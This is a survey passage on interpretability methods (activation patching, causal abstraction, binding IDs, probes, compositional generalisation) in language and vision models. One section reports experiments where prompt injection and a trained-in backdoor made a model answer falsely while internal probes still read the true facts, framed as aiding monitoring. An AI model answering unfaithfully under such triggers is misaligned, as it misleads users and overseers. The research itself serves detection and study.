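Erasing an attribute can show only that the network needed something in the erased directions. Activation patching allows a more specific test, because replacing one activation with another should produce a particular new answer. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, describe the procedure for short texts. With an example about jobs, it has four steps:

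1. Run the model on the target text, "Laura is a physicist. Greg is a nurse.", and save the activations at every layer and token.
2. Run it on a source text with the same form, such as "Alice is a teacher. Bob is a judge."
3. In the target text, replace the activations at "physicist" with those at "teacher".
4. Ask for Laura's job.

If the model answers "teacher", the replaced activations encode the job. If it still answers "physicist", either it doesn't use those activations for this question or it has the same information elsewhere.

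Later tokens can take in information from earlier ones, so changing "physicist" could also change the activations at "Greg" and "nurse". Feng and Steinhardt kept the activations of the later names and attributes fixed to test only what each token itself stores. Researchers can also locate information more precisely by patching only part of a token's activations, such as the output of one attention head or a few directions in one layer.

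### Testing a proposed variable

Patching locates information but does not by itself show how the network uses it. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, adds a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named variables, match each variable to a place in the network, and check whether replacing a variable's value has the same effect in both the algorithm and the network. This replacement is called an interchange intervention.

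Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that certain directions in layer 5 hold S. The test is as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, such as 4 + 5 + 9.
2. In the algorithm, give S its value from the source, which is 9. The algorithm's output for the base is now 9 + 3 = 12.
3. In the network, replace the part of the base activation that should hold S with the same part of the source activation.
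4. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

In the third step, if P is the projection onto the chosen directions, the new activation vector is

h_new = (I − P) h_base + P h_source

The share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The test is informative only if the inputs are chosen so that rival hypotheses predict different outputs. If the same directions instead held T = b + c, T would be 5 + 9 = 14 and the network would output 1 + 14 = 15, so this pair distinguishes the two hypotheses. With 4 + 5 + 6 as the source, both hypotheses predict an output of 12 (9 + 3 for S, 1 + 11 for T), so a network could pass the test whichever variable it used.

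### Tags for names and jobs

Feng and Steinhardt used interventions to study how a language model tracks which attributes belong to which of two people. The example of Laura and Greg comes from Feng's summary of this research for a symposium, which Leshinskaya and Webb introduce in *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*. In most of the experiments, Feng and Steinhardt instead used names and countries, and asked the language model LLaMA-30b which capital city each person lived in.

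Their hypothesis was that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. "Laura" and "physicist" both carry tag 0, and "Greg" and "nurse" both carry tag 1. To answer a question about Laura, the model looks for the job with her tag. This is the matching of identifiers that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, and it predicts the result of several changes:

| Change to the activations | Laura's predicted job | Greg's predicted job |
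|---|---|---|
| None | Physicist | Nurse |
| Replace "physicist" with "teacher", the first job in another text | Teacher | Nurse |
| Move the two jobs' activations to each other's positions | Physicist | Nurse |
| Exchange only the tags of the two jobs | Nurse | Physicist |
| Exchange only the tags of the two names | Nurse | Physicist |
| Exchange the tags of both jobs and names | Physicist | Nurse |

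The experiments with names and countries confirmed the replacement prediction. If the activation at "physicist" recorded that the job was specifically Laura's, replacing it with the activation for Alice's job should not have led the model to assign that job to Laura. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country, the model gave the new country for the new name. When asked about the old name, it assigned about equal probability to all the answers.

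To move activations, the researchers changed the signals that encode each token's position in a transformer. Exchanging the two names' positions had almost no effect. Exchanging the countries' positions had a small effect, but this was part of a gradual trend in which any country became more likely the later it appeared, regardless of whom it belonged to. Whatever links a name to its country therefore moves with the activations, and the model doesn't use their positions in the text to match them when it answers.

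To change the tags alone, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that a model adds them to the content:

activation of attribute a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

They then estimated the difference between the two tags, b(1) − b(0), by averaging over 500 samples with different countries, so that the countries' content roughly cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange the tags. Without any change, the model's answers matched the original pairs at least 99% of the time. Exchanging the tags of only the names or only the countries reduced this to at most 3%. Exchanging both restored the original pairs in 97–99% of cases, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

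The tags also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs of names and countries, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own differences, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with those from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. Combinations of tags often worked as tags too, if they were far enough apart. When two tags were nearly the same, the model could not distinguish the pairs and was right about half the time.

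Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families had binding IDs, and exchanging them was more effective in larger models. For one question-answering task, however, Feng and Steinhardt found that a model bound items directly to each other instead of using binding IDs.

These results are strong evidence for a reusable part and a rule for using it. Decoding alone could not provide that evidence. The same tag works with many different names and countries, and matching tags determines the answer. But the experiments covered only two or three pairs, and the estimated tags come from the order of the pairs. The tags might therefore mean "first pair" and "second pair", and so be independent of content but not arbitrary.

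### Reading out whole statements

If bound tokens carry similar tags, a researcher can decode complete statements by combining attribute probes with a measure of how similar the tags are. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their texts described two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method has three steps:

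1. At each token, a linear probe for each domain (names, countries, occupations, foods) either picks a value or finds none.
2. For every attribute it finds, the method measures the binding similarity between that token and each name.
3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

For the example text, the probes detect "Laura", "Greg", "physicist" and "nurse". If "physicist" is more similar to "Laura" than to "Greg", the method outputs WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It chooses the relation from the domain, so any occupation produces WorksAs, and it could not distinguish Laura being a physicist from Laura only having interviewed one.

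The binding similarity of tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

where z_s and z_t are their activation vectors at layer 15, the columns of U are the directions that carry binding, and S gives each direction a weight. To find these directions, Feng and colleagues measured how small changes to a name and an attribute jointly affected the strength of their pairing. This produces a matrix of second derivatives, called a Hessian, and they kept its 50 most important directions out of 5,120. Exchanging two names' activations in these directions alone exchanged their attributes. It also worked for a third name, although the directions came from texts with only two. The similarity measure itself did not clearly separate the second name from the third, so the method is less reliable for texts with more than two people.

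They trained the probes only on simple English templates. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. The comparison was with asking the model directly about each person:

| Texts | All six statements right: asking | All six statements right: probe | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
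| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, prompt injection | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, prompt injection | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, prompt injection | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, backdoor | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The overlap is the number of statements in both the decoded set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. If five of six decoded statements are right, the overlap is 5/7, or about 0.71. A probe that found every attribute but assigned them all to the same person would score 3/9, or about 0.33. The method got the same score on the templates when 50 random directions replaced the binding directions.

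Many of the errors come from the attribute probes. On the stories, the four probes found the right values 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, and the full method was right in 55%. For Spanish, the same calculation gives 35%, and the full method was right in 26%. On this estimate, when all four values are right, the method pairs them correctly about three quarters of the time or more.

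In the last four rows, the model's own answers were much worse than the probe's. A prompt injection is an instruction inserted into the prompt, which in this case led the model to answer incorrectly. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model. Feng and colleagues also tested gender bias. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes their comparison of texts that fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse, with texts that contradicted it. Asking the model directly worked well for the stereotypical texts and much less well for the others. The propositional probes were more robust, and the paper reports that its own method, which tracks relations as well as people, was even more reliable.

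Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully and then answer unfaithfully. This finding is useful for monitoring, but it is not very surprising in some cases, because a model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly may need the correct pairs to avoid them. The finding is also limited to descriptions in which nothing changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested texts in which operations changed the contents of boxes. Probes found no consistent record of all the boxes at the final token in Llama-3.1-70B. The model may instead keep the information at separate tokens and combine it when needed, so the result is evidence against a single up-to-date summary but not against every kind of world model.

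### Variables in abstract patterns

A tag shows which items belong together, but solving an abstract pattern takes something closer to a variable in algebra. In "dog cup dog", the third word repeats the first, a pattern usually written ABA. "Dog cup cup" has the pattern ABB. After a few examples of ABA, a model should complete "pen hat" with "pen", even though none of the examples contained "pen".

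In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identified three kinds of attention heads in Llama3-70B that together solve such tasks. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert each token into an abstract variable, such as A or B, based on how the token relates to the others. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which variable comes next. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that the predicted variable stands for in the current sequence.

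Patching can distinguish a head that carries a variable from one that carries a word. Suppose the next item in the source text is the variable A, which stands for "dog", and in the target text A stands for "pen". Patching the head's output from the source into the target should make the model answer "pen" if the head carries the variable, or "dog" if it carries the word.

Researchers had disagreed about whether success on such tasks reflects abstraction or surface patterns in the training text. The three kinds of heads are evidence for abstraction in this model, but the model could still use variables only for short patterns and rely on surface patterns elsewhere. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a similar task also developed symbol abstraction heads, so these heads can form without a huge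 collection of text. These transformers reproduced only some of the signs found in Llama3-70B.

For the language of thought hypothesis, the heads are evidence of role-filler independence, because the same variable can stand for different words. They are little evidence of predicate-argument structure, because these tasks require only recognising which items are the same.

### Positions as indices in pictures

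Assouel and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both pictures and text. The model saw a picture of several coloured shapes with a caption describing all but one, and had to describe the remaining one. At the last token of the caption, the activations grouped first by that object's position, most clearly in layers 19–20, and then by its colour and shape, in layers 23–27. This suggested that the model finds the object's position and then uses it to look up the object's features.

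They tested this with pictures of two objects, by patching the outputs of single attention heads at the last token. Suppose the picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. The caption begins "This is an image with a red square and a", so the next word should be "blue". The two tests used different source pictures with the same caption:

| Source picture | Prediction for a head that carries the position | Prediction for a head that carries the features |
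|---|---|---|
| Blue circle on the left, red square on the right | "Red", because the patch points to the left | "Blue", as before |
| Red square on the left, green triangle on the right | "Blue", as before | "Green" |

The heads that passed the first test, which Assouel and colleagues call position ID heads, were mostly in layers 18–21. Those that passed the second, called feature retrieval heads, were mostly in layers 21–27. When the model was about to describe an object, the feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the patches that showed it.

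In another experiment, Assouel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a given shape in pictures of four objects. They swapped the position tags of two objects by adding the average difference between the positions, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with names. They changed only the keys, which help determine what attention heads attend to. When they made this change in layers 21–28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases. The change was far less effective in earlier layers, or in all layers at once.

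The mechanism also helps to explain binding errors. The model makes more of these when objects share colours and shapes, and its activations then represent position less clearly. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's activations at layer 18 with an average from pictures in which no two objects were alike in both features and the missing object was in the same position:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, after patching |
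|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

This closed only about half the gap, even though the patch contains the correct object's position. The remaining errors suggest that position isn't the only problem, although an average activation may also be an imperfect replacement.

Position plays a role here like that of location in Treisman's theory. Assouel and colleagues also compare their indices with those in psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's theory, in which people point to objects without first describing them. Unlike such a pointer, a tag for a position in a still picture doesn't have to follow a moving object. The experiments covered only one model.

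### Several ways to retrieve the same item

The tests of binding IDs used at most three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 groups and found that order is not enough to explain how language models retrieve bound items. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They tested two of the models on all ten binding tasks and the others on two tasks.

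Their experiments distinguish three mechanisms. A positional mechanism finds the group by its place in the list. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the item in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has found.

To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose inputs for which each mechanism leads to a different answer. The target text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They then patched the last token's activations from the source into the target:

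| What the patched activations carry | Value from the source | Answer in the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the group | Second | Jam |
| Item in the question | Ann | Ale |
| Pointer to the answer | Pie | Pie |
| None of these | – | Tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism accounted for most answers at the beginning and end of the list, but for only about 20% in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the predicted one, as if the mechanism located the group only approximately. In the middle, the other two mechanisms contributed more. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, as "pie" does in "Ann loves pie", and on the reflexive one when the answer came first.

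This difference arises because tokens in these models can take in information only from earlier tokens. The token "pie" can contain a record of "Ann", so a question about Ann can lead directly to "pie". But "Ann" comes before "pie" and cannot contain a record of it, so to find who loves pie, the model must first get a pointer to "Ann" from a later token.

A pointer to "pie" and the word "pie" would have the same effect in this test. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the target text. A pointer would then have nothing to point to, so patching it in should not make the model answer "cod". The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the layer where they had found the pointer. It did when they patched the next layer, because the activations there already carried the answer itself.

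They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] (1 if i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] (1 if i = i_R)

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve whose width σ depends on i_P, so the positional mechanism can be imprecise in the middle of the list. The other two mechanisms each add weight to a single group. For Gemma-2-2b on a task about music, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

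The similarity of 0.95 is for averages over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so the formula may predict single answers less well. The results do show that no single mechanism is enough. Leaving out the reflexive mechanism lowered the similarity to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, and leaving out the lexical mechanism lowered it to 0.75 when the answer came last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. The balance between the mechanisms changed little at first, but as the filler grew to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became vaguer for early groups. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

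This is consistent with the evidence for content-independent tags, since order works well in short lists. But the lexical mechanism depends on which items are in the pair, so a successful swap of tags in a short text doesn't show how the same model handles a long one.

### Relation vectors

Tags also leave out what the relation is. In the symposium that Leshinskaya and Webb organised, Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson presented evidence that language models represent some relations as reusable vectors. Each prompt contained a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" and "cold", and a new pair to complete. Certain attention heads in the early and middle layers produced similar outputs for the same relation, whether the words were in English or another language and whether the question was open or multiple choice. The heads did this for antonyms and translation but not for predecessors and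 successors, such as the next letter of the alphabet.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to construct such vectors, which patching alone did not find. An earlier method uses patching to choose the heads that most help a model complete the task, then adds up their average outputs to form a function vector. Function vectors for the same relation contained more than the relation, even when built from more varied examples. The paper therefore ranks the heads by how consistently their outputs group prompts by relation, then adds up the average outputs of the top three to form what it calls a concept vector.

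*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that different heads produce the two kinds of vector. Patching selects heads with a strong effect on the answer, but their outputs differ sharply between formats, such as open and multiple-choice questions. The heads that encode the relation more abstractly are not the ones that mainly drive the answer. Opiełka and Stevenson reported that relation vectors do influence the model's behaviour, which is consistent with this if the influence is relatively weak. The relation-encoding heads sometimes represented the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong.

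The method looks for a vector that stays the same across examples, so its negative result for successors does not show that the network lacks a general rule for them. A network could compute the next weekday by rotating a point around a circle. The rule would be the same each time, but the change from Monday to Tuesday would have a different direction from the change from Thursday to Friday, so a search for one fixed vector could miss the rule.

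### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can produce activations that never occur in normal use. In the idealised circle of weekdays, the average of all seven days is the centre, which represents no day. If a researcher replaces the activation for "Tuesday" with this average and the model fails, it may have failed because the activation is unusual and not because the day is missing. This is a serious problem for erasure, where the main evidence is worse performance.

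One response is to use only activations from real inputs, as most patching does. This helps, although a real activation can still be out of place in another text. Feng and Steinhardt's control with random vectors shows that their model still works after changes of that size. The best protection is to test a specific prediction. A damaged model might well fail to give Laura's job, but it would be unlikely to answer "nurse" for Laura and "physicist" for Greg, and then return to the original pairs after a second change.

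A second problem arises when researchers patch only some directions. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose that for an input x, a network computes three activations and an output:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The output y equals x, and all of it comes from h₃. The first activation contains x but has no effect on y, while the second would affect y but is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches only the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 1 in the target and x = 5 in the source. The target activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though the patch did not change h₃. A probe along v would also recover x perfectly, so decoding and intervention can both identify a direction that the network doesn't normally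 use.

Patching the parts of v separately exposes the problem. Replacing h₁ alone has no effect on the output, and neither does replacing h₂ alone, because h₂ is 0 in both inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the practical cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The toy example still shows that a successful patch needs further checks.

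Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors avoid this problem. In the toy network, the difference between the average activations for x = 5 and x = 1 is (4, 0, 4), which has no component in the dormant direction because the activation there never varies. Directions computed from a Hessian can have such a component, since they depend on how sensitive the model is to a change, whether or not that change ever occurs.

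Causal abstraction has a third problem, which is the choice of where a variable is located. Researchers often use a mapping, called an alignment map, to translate activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The simplest maps select neurons or directions, but a flexible map can do the network's work for it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a layer holds a variable D, which is 1 if two bits are different and 0 if they are the same. The layer in fact holds only the two bits, and later layers compare them. A map can label the four possible activations as follows:

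| Bits in the layer | D | Other coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

To change D from 1 to 0 for the bits 0, 1, the researcher looks up the row that has D = 0 and the same other coordinate. That row is 0, 0. The network then outputs "same", as the hypothesis predicts. This intervention works for every pair of inputs, even though the layer never computes D. No linear map could do the same, because D is not a weighted sum of the bits.

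Sutter and colleagues' result about randomly initialised networks depends on the same weakness. The language models they tested could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", yet flexible alignment maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They also proved that, under fairly general assumptions, such a map exists for any network and any algorithm.

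Requiring linear maps would prevent this, but the test would then assume that the network represents its variables linearly, which is disputed. Another reply is to judge a map by how well it works on cases that were not used to fit it. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that questions about which algorithm a network implements are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. A map that only memorises which activation goes with which answer should fail on new inputs, but a flexible map that has learned the algorithm itself might not, so it is also useful to run the same procedure on a random network as a control.

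Feng and colleagues' experiments show why even linear maps should be tested on new cases. For comparison, they used gradient descent to find directions that exchanged the bindings of two names. These directions worked for those two names but failed to exchange the bindings of the second name and a third. When Feng and colleagues used 50 such directions in the propositional probes, the overlap with the correct statements on the simple templates was 0.35, compared with 0.33 for random directions and 0.99 for directions from the Hessian.

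## Behaviour on new combinations and comparison with people

Researchers can also look for reusable parts by studying only a network's behaviour. In a held-out-combination test, they leave some pairings of familiar parts out of the training data and check whether the network can still handle those pairings. They can also compare the network's answers with people's. These tests work even when nobody can access the model's activations, but networks with different internal codes can give the same answers.

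### The logic of a held-out combination

Suppose a researcher trains a network to name the colour and shape of a single object, using only red squares and blue circles, and then tests it on red circles. The result would show very little, because every red object in training was a square, and a network that called squares "red" would have made no mistakes. The researcher needs to add blue squares to the training data, so that colour and shape no longer always go together, while still leaving out red circles.

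A network that adds a vector for the colour to a vector for the shape should pass this test. With such a code,

h(red circle) = h(red square) − h(blue square) + h(blue circle)

because the vectors for "blue" and "square" cancel out. Any linear score follows the same equation. If the score for "red" is 1 for the red objects in training and −1 for the blue ones, the score for the red circle is 1 − (−1) + (−1) = 1, which is right.

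A network that uses an unrelated vector for each combination isn't guaranteed to pass a test on new combinations, so passing is evidence against that code. But passing doesn't show which code the network uses instead, because the plain sum also passes and a tensor product with overlapping vectors could too. To rule out the plain sum, researchers need scenes with at least two objects and a task that depends on which properties belong to the same object.

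### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity was about representations, but most later tests measure only behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, ask researchers to distinguish the two. A model's behaviour is systematic if it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly, while its representations are systematic if they contain the same parts in each combination.

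Some researchers grade tests of behaviour by three levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A model with weak systematicity can handle "Mary loves John" if it has seen both names in those positions in other sentences. Quasi-systematicity extends this to clauses inside other clauses. A model with strong systematicity can handle a word in a position where it never occurred in training, such as a name as a subject when it has seen that name only as an object. By this standard, most tests with coloured shapes test only weak systematicity. They may pair a colour with a new shape, but the colour always fills the shape's interior and never appears on its outline.

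Scores on a demanding test can overstate or understate a network's abilities. SCAN, a benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, tests whether networks can turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. In one version, a network trained on a verb only in isolation must follow longer commands that contain it. Other researchers then argued that networks could do well on SCAN with simple modelling tricks that require no structured representations. COGS, in which models translate sentences into logical formulas, had the opposite problem. In 2023, researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that preserved their meaning. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures, so their earlier failures were partly due to the notation.

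A network can also represent the variables a task depends on without using them. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a transformer learned a task that depended on several hidden variables. A probe could decode the variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only with an additional network that received the decoded variables directly.

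Large pretrained models raise a further difficulty, because outsiders rarely know which combinations were in the training data. A red circle is certainly not new to a model trained on pictures from the web. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves, and want any conclusion about representations to be supported by evidence from inside the model. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that a model that passes a properly designed test must have systematic representations. Even if they are right, researchers can only confirm this by examining the representations of models that pass.

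### When shared parts are not enough

A network that fails on new combinations may still have reusable parts. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) showed this using kernel models, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of representations and which approximate some neural networks. In the paper's models, the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so the representations are compositional by design.

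Suppose an input has two components, z₁ and z₂, such as a colour and a shape. For a combination from the training data, the model's output has the form

f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term lets the model memorise any answer for any combination it has seen. For a new combination, this term is missing, so the model can only add f₁ and f₂. With three or more components, it can also add terms for smaller groups it has seen together.

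Addition is enough for some tasks, such as deciding which of two items ranks higher, where the model can subtract the second item's rank from the first's. But it cannot learn to extend an equivalence to new pairs, for the same reason that a linear probe cannot tell whether two image patches belong to the same object. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must work out A = C from A = B and B = C. Its outputs should be high for (A, C) and (D, F) and low for (A, F) and (D, C), but both pairs of outputs have the same sum, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F).

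Even when addition is the right rule, the model may not learn it properly. In one task, each component stood for a number from −4 to 4, and the model had to give the sum. The training data contained only pairs in which at least one number was 0. During training, f₁₂ carries part of the answer, and that part is lost for new pairs. The model's answers for new pairs are therefore too small by the factor

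m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is how many numbers appear in training with every other number (only 0 does, so p = 1), and S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component. S is ½ if the representation encodes only single components, and smaller if it also encodes pairs. If S is 0.4, m is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the model's answer for 3 + 4 is about 4.7 instead of 7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shortfall a memorization leak. If four numbers appear with every other number, m rises to 0.89.

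Another task shows how the choice of held-out combinations can create a misleading shortcut. A context signal tells the model whether the first or the second feature determines the category. Each feature has three values that indicate category 1 and three that indicate category 2, so there are 36 pairs of features per context. In the hardest version, the researchers held out the nine pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Of the 27 pairs left in the first context, 18 belong to category 1. In this context, a model that always answers "category 1" is correct on about two thirds of the training examples but wrong on every held-out one.

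Some kernel models learned this shortcut and scored 0% on the held-out pairs, while others scored 100%, depending on how strongly they encoded each kind of combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three kinds of deep vision network on versions of both tasks made from photographs or handwritten digits. These networks also gave sums that were too small, and they scored below chance on the hardest version of the context task. A network can therefore fail a test on held-out combinations because of its training data, even if its representations share parts.

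### More data or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether vision models generalise better with more training data, varying the number of pictures separately from the number of combinations. They used two properties with n values each, giving n² possible combinations, and trained on k combinations for each value. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, a network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations. Each picture showed a single object, and other properties, such as its position, varied freely.

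Accuracy on new combinations improved with more values and more combinations per value, but not with more pictures of the same combinations. When the training data had little variety, the networks relied on misleading features. With moderate variety, they learned features that distinguished the values, but their activations came close to the sum of one vector per value only when the variety was high.

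Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the code is such a sum, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. As in the equation for the red circle, each subtraction yields the vector for one new combination, which the researcher can use to calculate others. This argument covers the whole grid only if the training combinations link all the values in one chain. If red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, the two groups are not linked.

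The researchers deliberately favoured the networks, for example by using the test combinations to choose the best version of each one, so failures are stronger evidence than successes. They also trained small classifiers on the activations of pretrained models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. Accuracy on held-out combinations was above chance but imperfect. Gaps in web data may partly explain the errors, since even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, has few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

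### Splitting image embeddings into attributes and objects

If a pretrained model represents a combination by adding its representations of an attribute and an object, researchers should be able to recover the two parts from its embeddings. Early results for CLIP were mixed. *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (2022) trained classifiers to recognise combinations from CLIP's scores for single concepts. A classifier for "sliced banana", for example, should give the most weight to "sliced" and "banana". On MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object, the largest weights went to the right concepts 51.4% of the time (68.5% for objects and 34.3% for attributes). When the classifiers received the true labels instead of CLIP's scores, the largest weights went to the right concepts 99.6% of the time.

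*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reported more favourable results. It represented each concept by the average embedding of the pictures that contained it, and found that a linear model could predict combinations such as "red sphere" from the scores for their parts. Mean average precision reached 0.971 on CLEVR, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. The simpler pictures and the use of labelled examples to define the concepts may explain the difference.

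Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, compared several ways to use such averages. For each attribute and object, they calculated an average direction, v(sliced) or v(banana), from training pictures, after subtracting the centre of all the embeddings. An earlier method adds the two directions and compares a new picture with the resulting vector for the pair. Vaish and colleagues instead compared the picture's centred embedding t with each direction separately:

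score(a, o) = cos(t, v(a)) + cos(t, v(o))

The table gives the accuracy of both methods in per cent. The model had to choose among all possible pairs, which for MIT-States meant 28,175 pairs (115 attributes × 245 objects).

| Dataset and model | Seen pairs: added | Seen pairs: separate | New pairs: added | New pairs: separate | Overall: added | Overall: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, CLIP | 31.2 | 25.2 | 8.6 | 12.0 | – | – |
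| MIT-States, DINOv2 | 27.2 | 20.6 | 6.3 | 9.3 | – | – |
| UT-Zappos (shoes), CLIP | 29.0 | 19.2 | 29.5 | 18.0 | – | – |
| Clothing16K, CLIP | 87.2 | 99.0 | 63.8 | 95.4 | 58.9 | 92.8 |
| Clothing16K, DINOv2 | 52.9 | 52.2 | 16.0 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 30.7 |

The table omits overall accuracy for MIT-States and UT-Zappos because the published figures are identical to those for attributes alone, which is almost certainly an error. On Clothing16K, overall accuracy is lower than accuracy on either seen or new pairs, which could not happen if all three figures came from the same predictions. The researchers may have adjusted how strongly the model favoured seen pairs, and used a different adjustment for each figure.

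With 28,175 possible answers, 12% is far above chance, so the directions carry over to new pairs. Separate scores worked better for new pairs on every dataset except UT-Zappos, where the shoes look similar and attributes are closely tied to types of shoe. Vaish and colleagues improved results on that dataset by rescaling the embeddings to spread them out.

They conclude that models can recognise new combinations without an explicit vector for each pair. But the separate score adds one term for the attribute and one for the object, so the best pair is the best attribute with the best object. The method therefore works like two single-attribute probes tested on new combinations. Success shows that the probes generalise, which a plain sum would allow. Each picture has only one labelled object, so the test doesn't require the model to bind attributes to objects.

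### Binding failures in CLIP and its successors

When a scene contains several objects, CLIP often appears to treat pictures and captions as unordered collections of concepts, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues described in 2023 as "bag-of-words" behaviour. Given a picture of a red square and a blue circle, such a model cannot tell the correct caption from "a blue square and a red circle". In 2024, Martha Lewis and colleagues investigated whether CLIP binds concepts, and Declan Campbell and colleagues examined the limits of vision-language models as a case of the binding problem.

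The current evidence suggests that the information is often present but not always used. According to Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, the failure appears when CLIP compares a picture with a text, not within either one. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that both pictures and captions contain a shared part s for the four words, and a part that records the pairing:

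| | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | s + b | s − b |
| Caption | s + c | s − c |

CLIP compares a picture's embedding with a caption's embedding by taking their dot product. If s, b and c are all at right angles, every picture has a dot product of s · s with both captions, so CLIP cannot pick the right caption. But a probe that reads the picture's component along b can tell the two scenes apart without error. The failure in this example comes from the comparison, not from the picture's embedding.

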